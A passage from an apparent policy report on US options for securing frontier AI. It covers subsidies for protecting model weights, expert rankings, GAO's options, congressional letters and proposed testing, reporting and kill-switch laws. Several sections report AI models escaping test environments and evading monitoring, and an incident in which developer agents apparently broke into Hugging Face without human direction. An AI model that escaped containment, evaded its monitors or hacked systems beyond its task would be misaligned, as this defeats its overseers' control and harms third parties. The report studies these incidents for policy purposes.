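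The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### The argument for public money

When a state steals a model's weights, the developer still has its own copy and can keep serving customers. If the state quietly used the model to plan cyberattacks, the developer might lose almost nothing, while the targets of those attacks could lose a great deal. Economists call such harm to others an externality. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, which would not affect the developer's peacetime profits.

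In a hypothetical example, a developer is deciding whether to spend $2 billion on a security upgrade that would cut the chance of a theft from 20 percent to 10 percent.

| | Developer | Whole country, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected saving from the upgrade | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of the upgrade | $2 billion | $2 billion |
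| Net result | $1 billion loss | $3 billion gain |

The developer would turn down the upgrade even though the country would gain from it. A grant of slightly more than $1 billion would change its decision.

Competition makes the problem worse. IFP (2025) argues that a developer spending enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind in the race with its rivals. A developer might therefore accept strict security only if its rivals had to accept it too.

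### Would developers pay anyway?

The result in this example depends heavily on how much the developer would lose. If a theft cost it $25 billion instead of $10 billion, the upgrade would save it $2.5 billion on average. The developer would then buy the upgrade itself, so a grant would waste public money. Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights. Gekker and colleagues describe the weights as representing billions of dollars of research and development. A rival that obtained them could undercut the developer's prices.

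Customers can also push developers to improve security. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects businesses and governments to demand more security than consumers do. But a bank that buys an AI service mainly wants the developer to protect its data, and may never ask whether a foreign state could copy the model. These incentives probably give most frontier developers enough reason to pay for SL-3 and perhaps much of SL-4. They are much weaker for SL-5, where each additional layer costs more and most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer.

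The largest developers could afford a great deal of security. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. This weakens the case for a grant, because a law requiring the $2 billion upgrade would produce the same $3 billion gain without using taxpayers' money. Unlike a grant to one company, the law would also apply to every competitor at once. Developers' ability to pay does not refute the argument about externalities, because it does not give them a reason to pay.

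In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare such a law with three alternatives, based on a study of seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They think legally required standards would improve security the most but also cost industry the most. Making security a condition of federal purchases, as section 1513 is meant to do for the Pentagon, would reach only developers that want government business. Industry-run certification would probably have weaker standards, to avoid putting companies off. Voluntary cooperation would cost developers the least but improve security only in certain areas.

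Subsidies would also give a few companies an advantage over smaller rivals, because only a handful of developers have models that would be top-priority targets for state attackers. A developer that expected a grant next year would also have little reason to pay for security upgrades now. Strict security requirements could hurt small firms too, but a law can limit the requirements to the most capable models.

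American nuclear regulation is a sensible model for dividing the cost. Plant operators pay for guards and barriers against a defined level of threat, but federal rules do not require them to defend against attacks by an enemy of the United States. Under the same split, AI developers would pay for SL-3 and SL-4, which Gekker and colleagues think private investment can achieve, and the government would provide the parts of SL-5 that companies cannot buy.

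### What governments could provide

Some of this help already exists, although most of it is not designed for frontier developers.

| Form of support | What it would involve | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure computing sites | Government-owned data centres that developers could use | Federal laboratories have secure sites, but there is no publicly known SL-5 site for frontier models |
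| Attack testing | Government hackers try to steal a developer's weights | A June 2026 memorandum directs agencies to help developers, which could include joint testing; no public results |
| Threat intelligence | Warnings about what foreign states are planning | The NSA has an AI Security Center; the proposed AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened |
| Staff vetting | Checks on finances, foreign contacts and travel | Available for classified work, but not for AI staff in general |
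| Shared research | Work on tamper-resistant chips and software that resists attack | DARPA has relevant software programmes, though not a dedicated SL-5 programme |
| Purchase commitments | A promise to buy from developers that reach a verified level | None known; the rules under section 1513 are unwritten |

Secure sites are by far the most expensive item. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then a small prototype that could run models but not train them, and finally full-scale sites that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Even $20 billion would be nearly eight times CISA's 2026 budget. The prototype is much easier to justify, because it would test the design and could also hold a model found to be dangerous after training. In August 2026 IFP was still recommending that the government agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in one of its own facilities.

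Government attack testing would cost far less, and private companies could not easily provide a substitute. Nevo wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every three months, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. The NSA's test for covered frontier models does not check a developer's defences. The agencies would have to keep their methods secret, so they might not be able to explain every weakness they found.

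Threat intelligence is also relatively cheap, but it is of limited use if nobody at the company has clearance to read it. Government vetting would help with clearances and with insider theft. Insider theft is a real risk, since a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. An ordinary employer can check criminal records and past jobs, but it can't find out whether an applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues list the adequacy of private vetting as an open question in their draft.

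Government-style vetting is intrusive and can cover mental health treatment, drug use and social media. Gekker and colleagues warn that excessive restrictions could slow research and drive away talented staff. The checks should therefore apply only to people who could access the weights or disable their protection.

Even a perfectly secure data centre would not protect what researchers know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An employee could reveal a developer's latest methods in a conversation, and a state that learned them could train its own model much more cheaply. This is another reason to fund vetting and counterintelligence before an expensive data centre.

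Purchase commitments would let the government pay for results. It could promise to buy a certain amount of computing from any developer that passed an independent SL-4 assessment, and pay nothing if none did. But someone would first have to write a standard precise enough for an assessor to use.

### How much weight to put on the expert rankings

Gekker and colleagues rank public-private partnerships sixth for importance and security standards seventh for cost-effectiveness. They started with five interviews, which helped produce a list of about 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then rated the importance of an expanded list at a workshop. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Seven more experts rated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted existing work on it. The formula was:

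cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Partnerships scored higher than standards for importance (38.5 against 32.5), but standards scored about three times as high for cost-effectiveness (0.54 against 0.17). "Cost" here means effort, including difficulty and coordination, so the ranking is not evidence that subsidies would be good value for money.

A single participant's rating could change the exact ranking. Participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted a 4 to 10 points and a 5 to 100. Partnerships would have risen from sixth place to at least fourth if one participant had rated them 5 instead of 4. The sample may also be skewed, because the researchers recruited through professional networks and only five of the 30 people they invited to the first interviews took part.

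Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI developers' security, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Irregular helped design the study. According to the disclosure statement, partnerships and standards could expand the company's market. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for overseeing agents. RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome, and asked them whether the method favoured the authors with conflicts of interest and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a serious safeguard, although reviewers cannot change who attended the workshop.

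The sources behind the case for public funding also share authors. Sella Nevo wrote the IFP essay and was a senior author of both RAND's 2024 report and the 2026 paper, and Irregular's Dan Lahav worked on the latter two. The sources' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. Before spending tens of billions of dollars on secure sites, Congress should get a cost estimate from people who would not be paid to build or test them.

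## Proposals for institutional change

A secure data centre would protect the model weights of a few companies. Most other reform proposals would cost far less. They concern who makes decisions, who checks that AI systems are secure, and who pays for ordinary security controls. Many of them appear in an assessment by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit body) and a pair of letters from two senators, all from autumn 2026.

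### GAO's 16 options

GAO released its assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*, on 20 November 2026. Its staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people from government, universities and industry, and held a several-day meeting of experts. They drew up four policy goals and 16 options.

| Goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Fill gaps in guidance and practice | Harmonise requirements; share more threat information; close gaps on AI privacy risks; apply basic security better |
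| Fill gaps in research | Study how to adopt AI safely; improve identity management for agents; expand AI testing environments |
| Govern AI tools throughout their life cycle | Keep a predictable fallback for critical functions; require human approval for consequential actions; buy AI products according to risk; validate tools' output; check that tools are worth having; appoint a senior person for privacy risks; restrict unpredictable AI in consequential functions until someone certifies it |
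| Strengthen the workforce | Maintain existing security skills; build AI expertise |

GAO presents these as options and does not recommend any of them. This makes them easier to ignore, because an agency must tell Congress what it has done about a formal GAO recommendation but does not have to report on an option.

The assessment mainly concerns AI for cyber defence. The experts thought the pace of AI and outdated frameworks made security tools hard to govern and trust, and several named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges. They were describing obstacles to using AI tools, so their comments are only indirect evidence that the frameworks fail to protect AI systems. The option on human approval would help with the obstacles to using AI tools, and it would also help protect AI systems by limiting what an attacker could do with a hijacked defensive agent.

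### The letters from Cantwell and Rounds

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, are more concerned with securing AI itself. On 13 October 2026 they wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the White House's new AI task force. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes their main reason, which was that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. The incidents probably vary widely in seriousness, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

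*Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that senators want NIST's AI centre, now called CAISSI, to lead work on measurable security standards. The standards would cover the environments in which developers train, test and internally use their models. Most of the rules for finished products do not cover these environments. CAISSI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories would become federal testing sites, and universities and qualified companies could also test models. The senators want CAISSI to have enough money and expertise for this work, but the committee's summary gives no funding figure.

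In their second letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November, the senators ask the task force for a plan that assigns responsibilities to agencies, sets milestones, and specifies the resources and legal powers required. They also propose a "grand challenge" to show that AI can shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting systems from it. They give equal weight to securing the AI agents that do this work, through limits on access, continuous monitoring and audits.

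Neither letter appears to have led to a bill by early December. The text of S. 3952, an AI standards bill that Cantwell cosponsored, dates from February (U.S. Senate, 2026). Cantwell's proposals go further than the priorities she shares with Rounds. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), developers could not release covered models until an independent audit confirmed that the models met federal standards. The two senators' agreement is therefore better evidence of bipartisan support for federal testing capacity than for a power to block a model's release.

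### What each reform would require

Some of these reforms need an act of Congress, but others need only a decision by the president or OMB, the White House budget office.

| Proposal | Legal power | Money |
|---|---|---|
| A lead agency or coordinator | An executive order, or a law if the arrangement is to outlast the president | Mostly staff |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | A presidential decision | More staff at CISA |
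| Mandatory security testing | A new law | A much larger testing budget, or fees from developers |
| Harmonised rules and incident reports | A law, where several regulators have separate duties | A shared reporting system |
| A permanent AI information-sharing centre | None to open it; a law to guarantee it | Annual funding or membership fees |
| Deadlines for AI controls and automatic adoption | An OMB memorandum for agencies; new purchasing rules for contractors | More staff at NIST |
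| Grant conditions that cite the controls | A law or, where existing law allows, the terms of the grant | The grants themselves |
| A separate budget line for securing AI | An OMB instruction or text in a spending law | None for the accounting itself |

### Who decides

Members of Congress who wanted a federal plan for AI-enabled hacking asked different officials for one. In May 2026, 35 House members asked the National Cyber Director for a joint response plan with industry, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026). They were worried about fixing flaws once they were found. Their letter, from Representative Latta's office, notes that more than 99 percent of the flaws Anthropic had found with its Mythos model remained unpatched in early April. A letter published by Senate Democrats asked the Department of Homeland Security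 for its own plan by 1 July, and Cantwell and Rounds then wrote to Clayton.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants CISA to be the lead agency for cyber threats to the AI sector. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, argues that CISA already has the legal mission, manages eight other sectors and is used to handling problems that cross between them. Alternatively, Congress could let the National Cyber Director assign tasks to agencies and require changes to their AI security budgets. The director's office, established by law in 2021, currently mostly advises and coordinates.

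Johnson (2026) reports in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicts that formally choosing a lead agency would start a bureaucratic turf war. But the agencies' responsibilities already overlap, and a law could at least settle which of them makes the final decision. It could make the National Cyber Director responsible for resolving disputes and CISA responsible for helping operators, without moving the NSA's classified work. CISA would still need to rebuild its staff to provide that help.

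The same advocacy report calls on the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the 16 existing ones, which include water and energy. Johnson reports that designation can bring free incident response, security software and threat intelligence. The proposed sector is very broad and includes model weights, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that run models.

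Americans for Responsible Innovation applies four tests that CISA proposed after Congress ordered a review of the sectors in 2021:

- Do the assets form a coherent sector?
- Would disruption be debilitating?
- Do existing rules leave a gap?
- Would the sector benefit from coordination?

The third test is the easiest to meet, since American law contains no general duty to protect model weights. The argument on disruption is also good, because many industries depend on a few models, and Johnson mentions Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's data centres. The argument on coherence is weaker, because a chip factory, a data centre and a team that trains models have different owners and face different threats, and the information technology sector already covers much of this.

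Hayden expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, but possibly through an existing sector. He notes that the space and cloud industries have asked for the same treatment. Designation also does not guarantee a thorough risk assessment. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) found that the agencies responsible for existing sectors had all submitted AI risk assessments, but that none was complete.

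A narrower designation would answer much of this. It could cover only frontier developers and the companies that store their weights, perhaps as part of the information technology sector. But designation mainly offers help and does not require developers to secure anything, which conflicts with the advocates' view, in Justice's *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, that voluntary corporate measures are not enough. CISA has few staff to spare for some of the world's richest companies, so it should reserve its most expensive services for developers that agree to a minimum level of security.

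### Who checks

Developers largely choose who examines their unreleased models. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in September that OpenAI had invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators can publicise some findings, such as potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements restrict what else they can discuss. Painter also testified that other AI systems now do much of the monitoring of agents. An outside tester would therefore have to examine the monitors as well as the model.

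Mandatory federal testing would stop developers from choosing their own testers. At a House hearing on 2 December, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation called for testing requirements, incident reports and independent evaluations, White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. A draft Senate bill would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies, letting the government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

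Representative Eric Burlison raised the main objection at the December hearing, that laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised computer access already exist. He wanted to know where they were inadequate before Congress wrote new ones. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, likewise said that the commission can already investigate developers' data security practices. He suggested a defined duty to reduce grave risks if regulators found that current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm.

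Burlison's question has a fairly good answer. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but OpenAI says no human directed its agents to break into Hugging Face. Prosecutions and lawsuits also come after the damage, and a court cannot recover stolen model weights.

A law should require testers to check whether an agent can reach the internet from its test environment, who can copy the weights, and whether staff can stop a run. It should not require models to resist every malicious prompt, because that would either ban all models or encourage meaningless certificates. The law should also publish the test criteria, since senators have already complained about secrecy in the voluntary system. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, calls the standards for judging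 national security risk "opaque". Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that the administration had told NIST's AI centre to stop publishing its test findings.

Representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors told GAO that conflicting and redundant cybersecurity rules made their jobs much harder, according to *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026). A 2024 Senate bill by Gary Peters and James Lankford would have had the National Cyber Director lead a committee to reconcile such rules, but it died at the end of that Congress.

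The federal government also hasn't finished its incident reporting system. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022 to make operators tell CISA about serious incidents within 72 hours. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the December hearing that, until CISA implements the law, information reaches the government only "in some soda straw way" (White). Even then, the law will place the duty to report on organisations that suffer an incident. It might require a company like Hugging Face to report but not the developer whose agents attacked it. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to report.

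Regulators could agree on a common form, with shared definitions and a first deadline, and each could then ask its own follow-up questions. They may object that harmonised rules would only match the weakest existing standard, or that a bank and a power station need different rules. These are good arguments against identical security requirements but weak ones against a common form.

A permanent AI information-sharing centre would pass on warnings from such reports. The administration proposed one in 2025, but it does not appear to have opened. Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles only flaws that someone can patch, so it is not a full substitute. Critics could still reasonably call the centre a duplicate, but the two could share staff and systems.

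Funding is the harder problem. Senate Democrats complain in their letter that the Department of Homeland Security suspended funding for the states' information-sharing centre even though Congress had mandated it. A law establishing an AI centre would therefore not be enough to keep it open. Fees from large AI companies would make the centre less dependent on the government, but it would have to give small utilities free access and prevent its funders from deciding which warnings to publish.

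### Who pays for the controls

NIST has no binding deadline for finishing its AI control overlays, and finishing them will not automatically trigger any further action. Cantwell and Rounds want faster standards and measurable milestones, but their November letter sets no date for any control to be ready or mandatory. A stronger proposal would set a deadline for each overlay and make compliance with that overlay a condition of new federal AI contracts a year later.

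OMB's Circular A-130 already generally gives agencies one year to bring existing systems into line with new NIST standards and guidelines. But NIST describes the overlays as optional, so OMB would have to require agencies to use them. FedRAMP and the Pentagon could then apply them to suppliers.

The strongest objection is that a deadline could force NIST to publish poor controls, which contracts would then spread across the government. The EU had a related problem when it set fixed dates for its AI duties and then had to postpone them because the standards were late. OMB could reduce the risk by starting with a few measures that NIST understands well, such as separate accounts for agents and tests after a model changes. It could also keep a 90-day period to reject or amend an overlay. Contractors would pay for compliance at first, then recover some of the cost through higher prices.

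Congress could also make the controls a condition of grants. The House-passed PILLAR Act comes close, since it would ban grant purchases that do not align with CISA's guidance. Such a condition would burden small towns and could also raise a legal problem. The Supreme Court has held since 1981 that Congress must state grant conditions clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting, and a condition to follow "current NIST controls" could change after a state had taken the money. Citing a dated edition of the controls would solve this problem.

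A separate budget line for securing AI would be the cheapest reform. OMB already adds up civilian agencies' cybersecurity spending, which came to about $13 billion in the 2025 request. It could ask agencies to report separately what they spend on protecting AI systems and on using AI for defence. No official or legislator appears to have proposed exactly this, although the senators' request for CAISSI funding addresses part of the problem.

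Agencies could respond by relabelling old projects, but GAO could check a sample for this. A third category would cover work that serves both purposes, such as research on secure code. The accounts would not give anyone more money, but they would let Congress see whether an increase for "AI and cybersecurity" had paid for any protection of AI.

### How long a voluntary standard takes to become a duty

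In May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, a few months after the discovery that Russian hackers had entered federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds software. The order led OMB to make two sets of voluntary NIST guidance mandatory, but only one received public funding.

NIST published its guide to zero trust in August 2020. Seventeen months later, in January 2022, OMB told agencies to meet specific zero trust goals by the end of September 2024, about four years after the guide was published. Congress put $1 billion into a fund for modernising federal technology in March 2021, and that September the fund gave about $60 million to zero trust projects at three agencies. OMB told other agencies to use existing budgets or apply to such funds, and to estimate what they would need for 2024.

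NIST published its advice on secure software development in April 2020. In September 2022 OMB required agencies to use only software whose makers attested to following it. CISA did not finish the attestation form until March 2024, and suppliers got no federal money for the work. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement and let agencies decide whether to ask for the form.

Funding may not explain the different outcomes, since OMB can direct agencies more easily than suppliers and a new administration thought the attestations were too burdensome. But the withdrawal is a good argument for putting AI contract rules into law, because one OMB memorandum can undo another. The timing is also discouraging, as the two duties arrived 17 and 29 months after NIST's first publications. If NIST finished its AI overlays at the end of 2027, the same intervals would lead to a binding duty between May 2029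 and May 2030.

### What the new Congress could do

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. Sponsors may reintroduce unfinished bills such as the FRONTIER Act. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to that bill after the Hugging Face incident.

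Congressional oversight could begin immediately because it does not need the president's signature. Committees could demand the Pentagon's overdue AI security reports if they have not received them, ask OMB what grant money it found, and call CISA and Treasury to explain which agency is responsible for what. They could also subpoena documents that the administration wants to keep private, though a court dispute over a subpoena could take months.

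Spending bills are the next opportunity. If Congress has not finished the 2027 bills by January, the new majority could use them to set a specific amount for CAISI and require agencies to report their AI security spending separately. Otherwise, it could do both in the 2028 bills, which are due by October 2027. The president would have to sign the bills, but he would find it harder to reject a whole spending bill over a few million dollars for testing than to veto a separate AI law.

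Mandatory testing or a power to block models would be much harder to pass. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so supporters would need Republican votes, and Rounds has so far joined Cantwell on standards and testing capacity. President Trump's June order also explicitly avoided creating a licensing system. A law that paid for federal test sites and required developers to report escapes would have a better chance than one that required approval before release.

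The 2028 defence act is probably the best place for the contract rules. Section 1513 set no deadline for the Pentagon to finish the supplier framework. The 2028 act could set one, and direct the department to use NIST's overlays when they are ready. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, usually in December, so the deadline could be law by the end of 2027.
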